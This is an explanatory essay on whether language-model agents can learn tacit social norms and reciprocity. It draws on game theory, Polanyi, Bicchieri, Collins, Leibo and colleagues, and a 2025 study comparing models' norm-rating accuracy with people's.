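# The "human touch" in cooperation: can AI systems learn unwritten norms and reciprocity?

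## What people know without saying when they cooperate

People cooperate partly by following rules that nobody has written down. They take turns, return favours, avoid those who have let others down, and can often tell when a partner's silence means no. Researchers have mostly studied two parts of this ability, unwritten norms and reciprocity. Unwritten norms are standards that a group maintains through its members' reactions, and reciprocity means answering help with help and harm with harm. AI systems built on language models now act for people in settings that depend on both, and a growing number of experiments test whether these systems can learn them. The experiments take their concepts and most of their methods from philosophy, game theory and psychology.

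### Two cars and one gap

Two cars approach each other on a residential street in Britain. Parked vehicles have narrowed the road to the width of one car, and no sign gives either driver priority. One driver slows and pulls in behind a parked van. The other lifts a hand from the wheel and drives past. The exchange takes a few seconds, and neither driver speaks.

For this to work, both drivers must see that only one car will fit and judge which of them can stop more easily. The driver who pulls in must know that pulling in counts as an offer and assume that the other driver knows it too. The driver who accepts should acknowledge the favour and must go promptly, because hesitation leaves both of them guessing. If a second car is following close behind, its driver has to work out whether the offer applies to them too.

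*That's a bit of a tight squeeze!* (Youssef, Waterson and Plant, 2025) analysed 175 decision points from recordings of nine British drivers thinking aloud on a 7.3-mile route in Southampton. The drivers made four main assessments, including what the other driver intended and whether either side of the road had a usable gap. Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found that drivers take pulling in as a sign of giving way, and staying in the middle of the road as a sign of not giving way. Drivers mostly signal through speed and position, and seldom with lights or gestures.

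It is harder to establish which rule drivers follow where a road narrows. Observers in Germany found that whoever reached the narrowing first generally left it first, which suggests "first come, first served", but other studies dispute that this rule exists. *Narrow passage interactions* (Youssef, Plant and Waterson, 2023) surveyed 243 people and found that the type of oncoming vehicle, being in a rush and having cars behind all change how likely a driver is to give way. Traffic researchers have not agreed on how to describe a practice that drivers manage without much thought.

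Written rules cover only part of what drivers need to know to cooperate, so someone who had learned them perfectly would still misread many other drivers. Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers on single-track roads should use passing places and give way to uphill traffic whenever they can. They should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and should never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. But *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) reports that drivers do flash to let each other in, and that they switch on their hazard lights to say thank you. Driving practice also varies from place to place. According to the paper, a driver in Bucharest has to react fast to merge at all, while the many mopeds and scooters in Thessaloniki call for a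 gentler style.

### Tacit knowledge

Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people can act on it but cannot fully put it into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose best-known statement of it is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with physical skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or a mistaken one, of how they do it.

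Polanyi explained this by separating two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what they attend to and subsidiary awareness of the particulars they rely on to do so. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will find that it loses its meaning. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness served only as one clue among others. The driver on the narrow road attends to the fact that the other driver is letting them through, and relies on a slight loss of speed and a drift towards the kerb, which they might not be able to list afterwards.

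Tacit knowledge may later be described, but people can have it without a description, and a description alone does not give it to them. Polanyi considered the objection that if researchers can film a skill and describe its movements, the knowledge could have been put into words all along. He replied that cyclists knew how to balance before anyone did the study, and that such descriptions stay incomplete because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover how to coordinate them. Teachers can likewise give instructions and point to examples, but pupils have to work out the rest themselves. Polanyi's examples are mostly skills of the individual body and eye. Giving way on a road also depends on what other people do and expect, and the sociologist Harry Collins later called knowledge that belongs to a community in this way collective tacit knowledge.

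### Social norms

A social norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour in a group, which members keep in force by how they react to those who keep or break it. A sanction is any reaction that makes breaking the norm costly, from silence or exclusion to a fine. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has worked out an exact account of what has to be true for such a norm to exist. According to Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, people follow a social norm when three conditions hold:

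- They believe that enough of the group conforms to it (an empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to conform, and may sanction them if they do not (a normative expectation).
- They prefer to conform on condition that both expectations hold (a conditional preference).

The conditional preference separates social norms from moral ones. "Everyone else does the same" is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues, but nobody accepts it for murder. A convention, such as driving on the left, needs only the empirical expectation, because people want to do what others do without being told they should. Giving way where a road narrows is partly a convention and partly a social norm. Both drivers want to avoid a stand-off, but the one who waits loses time, and a driver who always barges through saves time by making others wait. Other drivers resent this, so the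 normative expectation also applies.

Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they can be wrong. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members dislike a norm but keep following it because each mistakes the others' compliance for approval. An observer who recorded only behaviour would wrongly conclude that the group valued the norm. Such an observer could also miss a norm that people do hold. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, and hunted alone so that nobody could claim a share. An observer would rarely have seen an Ik return a favour, but the hiding makes sense only if the Ik had a norm of reciprocity and were avoiding situations in which they would have to return one.

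Prohibitions are especially hard for newcomers to learn because, when people obey them, there is no behaviour to observe. No code tells people not to stare at passers-by or touch someone they barely know during a conversation. Bicchieri thinks people learn such rules by trial and error, then follow them automatically when they recognise the type of situation the rules apply to. They may notice the expectations behind their behaviour only when someone fails to meet them. She therefore calls her definition a rational reconstruction. It predicts when people will conform and when they will stop, even if they don't reason through the three conditions each time.

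### Social dilemmas and reciprocity

Norms matter most when they conflict with self-interest. In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. The standard two-person case is the prisoner's dilemma. The players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and score points as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
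| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A scores more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so two players who care only about their own points end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A norm can change this. Suppose that anyone who defects on a cooperating partner loses 3 points to blame and guilt. Defecting on a cooperator then brings 2 points instead of 5, so a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate. A player who expects defection still does best to defect. Bicchieri argues more generally that a norm of cooperation turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where everyone follows the norm and one where nobody does. The norm also makes learning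 that the other player always cooperates a reason to cooperate, whereas in the bare dilemma it only strengthens the temptation to defect.

Repetition can support cooperation without any norm. Let w be the probability that the two players will meet for another round, and suppose that each follows a strict policy: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

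3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A player who defects now collects 5, and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperation pays at least as well when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying through by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, 2 points, divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection, 4 points. At w = 0.9 the cooperator expects 30 points and the cheat 14. At w = 0.2 the cheat expects more, 5.25 points against 3.75. Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who both expect defection will keep defecting however long the game lasts. If both know which round is the last, the argument for cooperation fails. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate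 in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

Under permanent retaliation, one slip ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder, since a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it remains the usual model of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. Because tit-for-tat forgives quickly, a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to good terms, scoring 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Deterring this requires 3 + 3w to be at least 5, where w is the chance of another round, so w must be at least two thirds. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round until something breaks the cycle.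 People usually do better by considering whether the lapse was intentional, a judgment that relies on tacit knowledge the game leaves out.

Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to their reputation for how they treat others. It does not require the same two people to meet again, but people have to hear how others have behaved and interpret what they hear. A refusal to help, for example, may be selfish or a deserved response to someone who never helps.

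### Trust and reliance

In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, but often one person has to go first and hope the other will cooperate. Trust here means making oneself vulnerable to another person in the expectation that they will not take advantage. Economists measure it with the trust game, in which an experimenter gives one player, the sender, some money. The sender may pass any part of it to a stranger, the experimenter triples that amount, and the stranger decides how much to give back. A purely selfish stranger would give back nothing, so a sender who foresaw this would send nothing.

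*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. In practice, the sender typically passes on about half, and the receiver returns about 37 per cent of the tripled sum. Starting from $10, the sender passes $5, which becomes $15. The receiver returns $5.55 and keeps $9.45. The sender finishes with $10.55, a gain of 55 cents, and together they have $20, up from $10. Trust therefore creates a good deal of value, but most of it goes to the person trusted. The sender breaks even when the receiver returns a third of the tripled sum, only slightly less than the average, and loses money if the receiver returns less than that.

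Trust differs from reliance. A driver relies on the brakes, and a driver who pulls in may rely on the oncoming motorist's wish to avoid a scratched door, but neither expectation depends on goodwill. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by how people react to failure. People are disappointed or alarmed when something they relied on fails, but feel let down by a person when their trust fails. A sender who knows that a machine returns exactly 37 per cent of every transfer is calculating rather than trusting. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount sent depends significantly on whether the partner is real or simulated, so participants do seem to treat the two cases differently. The amount sent is also an imperfect measure of trust because a sender may simply be generous or enjoy gambling.

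### What sustains cooperation among strangers

For two drivers who will never meet again, w is close to zero, so direct reciprocity cannot explain their courtesy. Knowable Magazine's *The secrets of cooperation*, an overview based on interviews with researchers, says that what makes people cooperate depends on the size of the group. Family ties and direct reciprocity may be enough where everyone knows everyone. In larger groups people rely on reputation, and when the group is too large for them to know each other's reputations, they rely on norms.

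People cooperate more when others can see what they contribute, whatever the size of the group. The behavioural scientist Erez Yoeli and colleagues reviewed attempts to encourage socially useful behaviour and found that making contributions public consistently raised participation, while cash and gifts did so only some of the time. Payment can even reduce participation, because onlookers can no longer tell whether someone acted from generosity or for the money.

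Punishing a defector usually requires some sacrifice. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), summarising a review by Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, points out that this makes enforcement a social dilemma too. Everyone benefits if somebody punishes, but each person would rather somebody else did it. Gossip requires less sacrifice. In an online experiment by Paul Van Lange, described in Knowable Magazine, participants could put money into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among them. In a group of four, for example, each euro paid in would bring its owner back only 50 cents. Participants played four times with different partners. Between rounds, some could pay to have a freeloader fined three times what they paid, and others could warn the freeloader's next group. Contributions rose when participants could gossip, but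 not when they could impose fines. That is only one experiment, but people also use gossip this way outside the laboratory. When researchers questioned 309 volunteers four times a day for ten days, the volunteers reported more than 5,000 instances of gossip, about 15 per cent of them concerning broken norms. Those who heard bad reports said they were less inclined to help the person concerned.

Ideas of fairness vary between societies. In a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Missouri, people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. In another study, volunteers in eight societies could share a reward equally with a stranger they would never meet. Some in every society did, and equal sharing was more common where the community judged it to be right. Expectations also respond to small cues. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told some participants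 in a sharing experiment that others had shared equally, and told different participants that others thought people should share equally. Only the report of what others had done increased equal sharing. This fits Bicchieri's definition, which requires an empirical expectation (that others do share) as well as a normative one (that others think people should). She adds that hearing what people should do may lead listeners to suspect that they don't do it. None of these mechanisms guarantees a good result, since the sanctions that sustain cooperation also uphold food taboos, dress customs and some harmful practices.

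### Language models and agents

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, adjusting the network's internal numerical settings to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which can continue a thank-you letter or a swindler's sales pitch with equal fluency. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for completing tasks. A model could learn something about norms at either stage, because the text contains many complaints, apologies and pieces of advice about how to behave, and post-training rewards some ways of treating people over others.

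A model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a text containing a goal, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions. The model writes its choice, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. An action may be sending an email, editing a file or, in an experiment, writing the single word "cooperate". In most such systems the model's internal settings stay fixed, so the agent can take a partner's past conduct into account only if the program includes it in the text. The Centre for Human Progress notes that agents of this kind already write code and submit documents for people. An agent buying for its user may also have to deal with another agent that is selling.

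## Why AI systems might lack this knowledge, and what would show that they have it

Language models learn about cooperation mainly from text, whereas people learn mainly from each other. Sceptics think models therefore lack knowledge that more text cannot supply. Their opponents reply that human knowledge of norms also consists of learned patterns, and that a network trained on enough writing can learn the same patterns. Experiments can help settle the dispute because the two sides expect models to fail in different situations.

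### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The most developed sceptical argument comes from Harry Collins, who since the early 1970s has studied how scientists pass on their skills. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge, according to what stops people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what the other person needs to hear. Collins found it among British scientists trying to copy a new type of gas laser, none of whom succeeded from written sources alone (Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, trace the difficulty to the lead joining a heavy capacitor to an electrode at the top of the laser. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would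 naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor just above the electrode. They did not need to know that the length of the lead mattered. Physicists later worked out why it did and could then write it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Polanyi calculated that a cyclist who starts to tip over must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of tilt. People can't ride a bicycle by solving that equation, but Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to.

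Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people draw on it by living in that society. Cyclists in traffic need this knowledge as well as balance, because the conventions of the road vary by place and change over time. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post about Collins's 2010 book, calls these conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". Collins says only that nobody can foresee how to make such knowledge explicit.

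The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together. A driver on a narrow street may know that a certain van always leaves at eight (relational), have a feel for the width of the car (somatic) and understand that pulling in counts as an offer to let the other driver pass (collective). A machine could acquire the first if a neighbour told it about the van and the second with good sensors, but the third is difficult in principle.

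Thornton objects that Collins confuses a task with the way someone knows how to do it. Collins treats bicycle riding as less tacit because a robot might do it by following a formula, but the robot doesn't change how people ride. Similarly, if a machine behaves politely, that shows polite behaviour can have more than one source, but it doesn't show what the machine has learned.

### The argument from socialisation

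The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pioneered this kind of criticism. He argued that chess grandmasters take in the board as a whole, whereas the programs of the time searched a tree of possible moves that soon grew too large to finish. He predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. He was wrong, because programs only needed to search a little further ahead and estimate the strength of the resulting positions. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, defends Dreyfus's account of how people play. Sceptics can still learn from his failed prediction that a correct account of human skill does not show what a machine can achieve by another method.

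Dreyfus thought that intelligence required a human body. Baum (2020) explains in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* that Collins disagrees, because people with severe physical disabilities still become fluent in language, though they need the company of people who speak it.

Early AI programs followed rules that programmers had extracted from human experts. Collins accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation, since they find patterns in what people have written and can in principle keep up as a society changes. But he thinks they start too late, because children first learn to speak and acquire basic moral concepts at home, then learn written language at school, and later pick up specialist knowledge in higher education or at work. A language model begins with written language, so its training is like a childhood that starts most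 of the way through school.

Collins thinks the early years matter because families restrict what a child encounters. A carer who always calls a rattle a rattle teaches the child that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are true. Collins speculates that moral understanding begins this way. The internet has no such restriction, so fringe and mainstream values appear side by side. A model can tell them apart only by statistics, which may not match their standing in society because people with extreme views are often the most active online.

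Collins argues that consciousness alone would not give a language model a stable picture of the world, although some critics say consciousness is what these models lack. He imagines a conscious newborn baby who can miraculously read and whose only upbringing is the entire internet. He argues that the baby would not form a stable picture of the world either.

Developers try to repair the gap in post-training, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. For example, an early version of GPT-4 gave an outline when OpenAI asked it how to make a bomb, and the developers then trained it to refuse. Collins regards such corrections as a substitute for upbringing, but one that does not supply the missing foundations. But he does not think the gap is permanent. If machines could understand speech and recognise objects well enough, people might bring them up in families, as researchers once tried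 with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky.

The argument gives a good reason to expect confusion about norms, but it does not prove that text is insufficient. A model predicts what comes next in a particular context, so it does not have to average everything it was trained on. The words that follow a description of a funeral differ from those that follow a description of a football match. Collins has also had to revise his position before. In an earlier book, which Baum reviewed, Collins argued that the main technique behind modern AI could not master language. One of his examples was the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg", which an automatic translator turned into French and back into English as "I plant with short leg". By 2024 he was praising language models for their fluency and criticising the substance of what they write instead.

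### A fringe paper and a riddle

Collins and Thorne support the argument with a case from physics. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Although its author was a physics professor and one recipient called the paper professionally done, the physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne conclude that such judgements rest on collective tacit knowledge. Physicists acquire this knowledge largely through conversations in small, closed groups, which language models have no access to.

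The case is informative about physicists, but Collins and Thorne did not test how a model would assess the paper. Several of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's record and the pattern of citations, also leave traces in writing. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text, but they argue that a purely statistical filter would exclude every radical idea, whereas physicists know they may be ignoring an unknown Einstein and consider some strange proposals, especially from colleagues who have earned respect. Newcomers to any group face a similar task when they work out whose complaints to take seriously.

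Collins and Thorne did test models on a riddle. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box contains a car, and each of the other two contains a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, and the reveal does not change that, because the host can always find a goat to reveal. The remaining box therefore has a two-in-three chance of containing the car, so a contestant who wants the car should switch.

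In Collins and Thorne's version of the riddle, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor may prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Staying is then the better choice, because the first box has a two-thirds chance of holding a goat and the other unopened box only a one-third chance. In late April 2025, the researchers put the riddle to 20 language models, and all 20 recommended switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but none raised the possibility that it might change what the contestant wanted. The researchers also received 14 replies from people and discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the standard solution. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a goat might now be worth more, although two of those people were confused about the odds.

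The people and the models did not face the same task. The researchers explained the original problem and its solution to the people before asking the new question, but gave the models only the new question. Someone who has just heard the answer, and then hears the question again with an apocalypse added, has reason to suspect that the apocalypse matters. The sample of ten people was also small, and the models date from early 2025.

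The result also doesn't show what the models lacked. They may not have known that survivors need food, or they may have known it but failed to use it because the riddle looked so familiar. Collins and Thorne call the second kind of failure overshadowing. For example, GPT-4o gave a 50 per cent chance of finding a cat alive when the cat was dead before it went into the box, because the question resembled Schrödinger's thought experiment. They concede that their own riddle might be an example of overshadowing. Asking the models separately whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

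Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the riddle within a year or two, either because people would discuss it online or because developers would add the answer. They had seen this happen with a 2023 version with glass doors. ChatGPT at first missed that the contestant could see the car, but later got it right. But if failure counts against models and later success counts only as copying, no result on a published riddle can count in the models' favour. A fair test needs new questions each time and the same introduction for people and models.

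### Norms as patterns in a network

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, take almost the opposite view. They agree with Collins that society comes before the individual, but they model each person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain. In their model, people act by completing patterns, in effect asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do there.

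In a simple example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She likes apples, so she will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she needs no reminder that plates are inedible, because the network already contains that information.

The example distinguishes two places where a norm can be stored. Explicit norms, such as laws, are rules that people can state and recall when needed. In a language model, they correspond to instructions or examples in the text it is working from. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand during a conversation, are hard to state exactly. Leibo and colleagues place them in the strengths of the connections between brain cells and, by analogy, in a model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. On this account,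 people struggle to explain their manners because they never stored them as sentences.

The theory also changes what a sanction does. Suppose that p(push in | c) is the probability that someone in context c pushes into a queue, and p(wait | c) the probability that they wait. A newcomer might start with

p(push in | c) > p(wait | c).

They then see other people scold someone for pushing in. With that event, s, added to the context, the order reverses:

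p(push in | c, s) < p(wait | c, s).

The scolding can teach bystanders as well as the person who pushed in. By Bicchieri's definition, a norm exists only when people have expectations about others and prefer to conform if those expectations are met. Leibo and colleagues require only a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning that makes one action more likely than another. They conjecture from this that groups will tend to keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them by observing sanctions.

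This is a theory of human behaviour, and the evidence for it does not establish that language models have human norms. Some of that evidence comes from brain recordings, in which language models predict activity in areas that process language. These results are more about how people understand words than how they choose actions. The theory also starts with adults who already know their culture and explains little about how children learn it, the stage Collins considers decisive.

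In people, repeated experience gradually turns explicit norms into implicit ones, and Leibo and colleagues think that people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict. An AI agent with fixed weights cannot make a norm implicit in this way. A norm it learns at work stays in its context, and older habits may override it.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) offers a third view. It compares large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants. A model summarises a culture, with some loss of detail, much as a price summarises what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, a model can contain many norms without belonging to the society that has them.

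Farrell and colleagues expect such summaries to be most accurate for situations that are common in the training text and least accurate for rare or new ones. They also argue that models lack capacities of intelligent agents, such as revising a picture of the world as evidence comes in and forming new goals. This description fits a model answering a single question better than an agent that acts, sees the result and keeps a record of it. Experiments are needed to show whether that record makes up for the missing experience.

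### Looking inside the network

A model could give the right answers about a norm for the wrong reasons, for instance by repeating memorised examples. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) proposes a way to tell the difference, using the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. In this account, a system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. It has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement of the rule. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, and requires a structure inside the system that causes all the behaviour the rule describes.

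A network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin" might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might use one mechanism for all sentences about the Eiffel Tower. The outputs could be identical in both cases. But if researchers alter the shared mechanism, every answer about the Eiffel Tower should change, whereas altering one memorised link should change only one answer.

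Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs that are related in meaning lead to their outputs through a common cause inside the system.
- Those inputs share a property that sets the common cause to work.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models represent words with similar meanings by similar sets of numbers, and that this similarity is enough for related inputs to follow the same path. Her reply loosens Davies's condition, so anyone who insists on the original version can reject her conclusion.

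Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited the model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to reworded prompts and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other facts, and later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network could work equally well, which casts doubt on whether the original method had located the fact.

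The experiment concerned facts, and a norm would be harder to isolate. An equivalent test might alter whatever leads a model to disapprove of queue-jumping. If the test succeeds, the model's judgements of queue-jumping should change at a bus stop, a bakery and an airport, while its view of lying stays the same. Even a clear success would show less than Collins is asking for. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge in this sense is limited. Finding it would show that a model treats certain cases as equivalent, but not whether a community would agree.

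### Text, origins and answerability

Collins argues that someone thoroughly immersed in a group's talk can pass for a member in conversation without ever doing what the group does, but he doubts whether writing can replace the talk. For prohibitions, writing may be a better source than watching people obey them, because people write complaints, requests for advice and novels about those who break them. Writing is less useful for things that nobody thinks to mention. For example, researchers had to ask drivers to think aloud to find out how they judge a narrow gap. Writing is also a poor guide to customs that are new or confined to one office or street. Text probably contains much of what is widespread and settled, but much less of what a newcomer to a particular group needs to know.

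It is hard to see why a model's unusual training should matter if it behaves exactly as a socialised person would, and Collins does not claim otherwise. His standard of success is a machine that can take a person's place in conversation without anyone noticing, and he objects that learning from text will eventually produce noticeable mistakes. Budding's two networks show how this could happen, since memorised answers and a general mechanism can give the same answer to every question in a test and then differ on the next one. How a model learned is therefore a reason to test it on unfamiliar cases, and it becomes a weaker reason for doubt if the model keeps succeeding there.

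Correct answers to questions about norms are not enough to show that an AI system will follow them. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots may have knowledge but do not use it as a basis for their own conversational behaviour, and that more data and training will not fix this. If he is right, a model could explain why people return favours and still fail to return one. Knowledge and conduct therefore need separate tests.

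It is less clear whether knowing a norm also requires being answerable to others. Collins denies that machines have knowledge, even when they perform a task well, because they do not share people's social and intentional life. That life includes having to explain oneself, accept blame and make amends. A program that barges through a narrow gap in traffic can only be corrected, not shamed as a human driver could be.

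Collins's career suggests that someone can know a group's standards without being answerable for meeting them. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and reports that he twice passed tests in which he had to answer questions as though he were one of them. He understood their standards without having to meet them in physics research of his own. An anthropologist can similarly understand a village's marriage rules without being bound by them. Answerability may still help people learn, since those who are blamed soon discover what a group minds about. It also gives others a reason to trust someone rather than merely rely on them. The related objection that models have nothing at stake is more about their motives than their knowledge.

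### What each position predicts

The table shows what each position implies for five kinds of test. Leibo and colleagues state their expectations about newcomers and stable norms, but most of the other entries are inferences from researchers' general claims.

| Test | Collins: socialisation | Leibo and colleagues: pattern completion | Farrell and colleagues: cultural technology |
|---|---|---|---|
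| Knowing familiar norms | Good where people have written a lot and agree, with odd lapses when a detail changes | Good, and responsive to situation and role | Good in common situations, worse in rare ones |
| Learning new norms | Poor if the norm is unwritten and the model has not taken part in the group | Good if the model can observe sanctions, though old habits may interfere | Poor, because the training text contains little that resembles them |
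| Reciprocating | Good in textbook games, poor when it depends on unspoken excuses or intentions | Similar to what people would do in the role and setting described | Typical human responses, with no aims behind them |
| Sustaining norms in groups | Conventions borrowed from human text, with little ability to adapt them | Stable norms that newcomers adopt | Agreement that mainly reflects shared training |
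| Cooperating with people | Smooth until a local, unspoken expectation matters | Smooth when the partner's culture matches the training text | Useful as a tool, with people supplying the judgement |

All three positions predict that models will do well on familiar norms, so a high score would not decide between them, even on a set as large as the 555 everyday scenarios that one research team used. The errors are more informative, since Collins and Farrell would expect them to cluster in unusual cases and in communities that write little.

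New norms provide the clearest test. Researchers can invent a group with an arbitrary norm, show a model how the group's members react to one another, and see whether the model follows the norm. Success would support Leibo and colleagues, provided that the norm does not resemble one in the training text and nobody states it outright. Failure would be harder to interpret because people might also fail with so little evidence, so a human comparison group needs to see the same material.

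Leibo and colleagues designed their theory mainly for norms between strangers, not for partners who remember each other, so it only partly covers reciprocity. If their mechanism applies anyway, a model should behave differently when the same payoffs are presented as a business deal than when they are presented as a favour between friends. So much has been written about the prisoner's dilemma that a model may reproduce a textbook strategy and ignore its partner. Researchers can check for this by changing the story and the payoffs, or by having the partner defect once with a good excuse.

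When testing groups of AI systems, the main risk is mistaking similarity for coordination. Twenty copies of one model may choose the same option because they have the same weights, without having learned anything from each other. A norm should depend on the group's history, so different groups of the same model should sometimes settle on different norms. Members should also react to violations, and newcomers who start with a different habit should adopt the group's.

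Tests with people come closest to Collins's standard, provided they last long enough for unspoken expectations to develop. Their results also depend on what people believe about the machine, since cooperation may fail if people don't trust it even though it has behaved well. Researchers can separate the effect of these beliefs from that of the machine's behaviour by telling some participants that their partner is an AI system and others that it is a person, while keeping its behaviour the same.

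## Testing whether a model knows the norms of everyday life

A direct way to test whether a model knows a norm is to ask it how acceptable people find an action and compare its answer with what people say. By this measure, the best models are more accurate about American manners than most Americans are. The models are less reliable at predicting how people react to a violation or how norms differ between countries, and they often fail to apply norms while carrying out a task.

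### Comparing a model with people's ratings

Researchers describe actions in particular settings, such as humming in a lift, and ask people to rate each one from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They take the average rating as the group's norm and ask the model to predict it. They then compare the model's error with how far each person's ratings are from the average. The ratings in this example are invented.

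| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humming in a lift | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Eating soup on a train | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Napping in a park | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 |

Ana's ratings differ from the averages by 1, 2 and 1 points, so her average error is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 points. Ben's is 1, Chloe's is 1.67 and Dev's is 2. The model's average error is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.6, lower than any of the four people's.

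In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 settings, including a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios. The researchers later gave each model the same scale, asked it to estimate the average American rating to two decimal places, and averaged its answers over five attempts.

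GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants. Because participants could answer only in whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still beat 553 participants. In August 2025 they repeated the test with newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | People it beat | People it beat, rounded | Average error | Average error, rounded |
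|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
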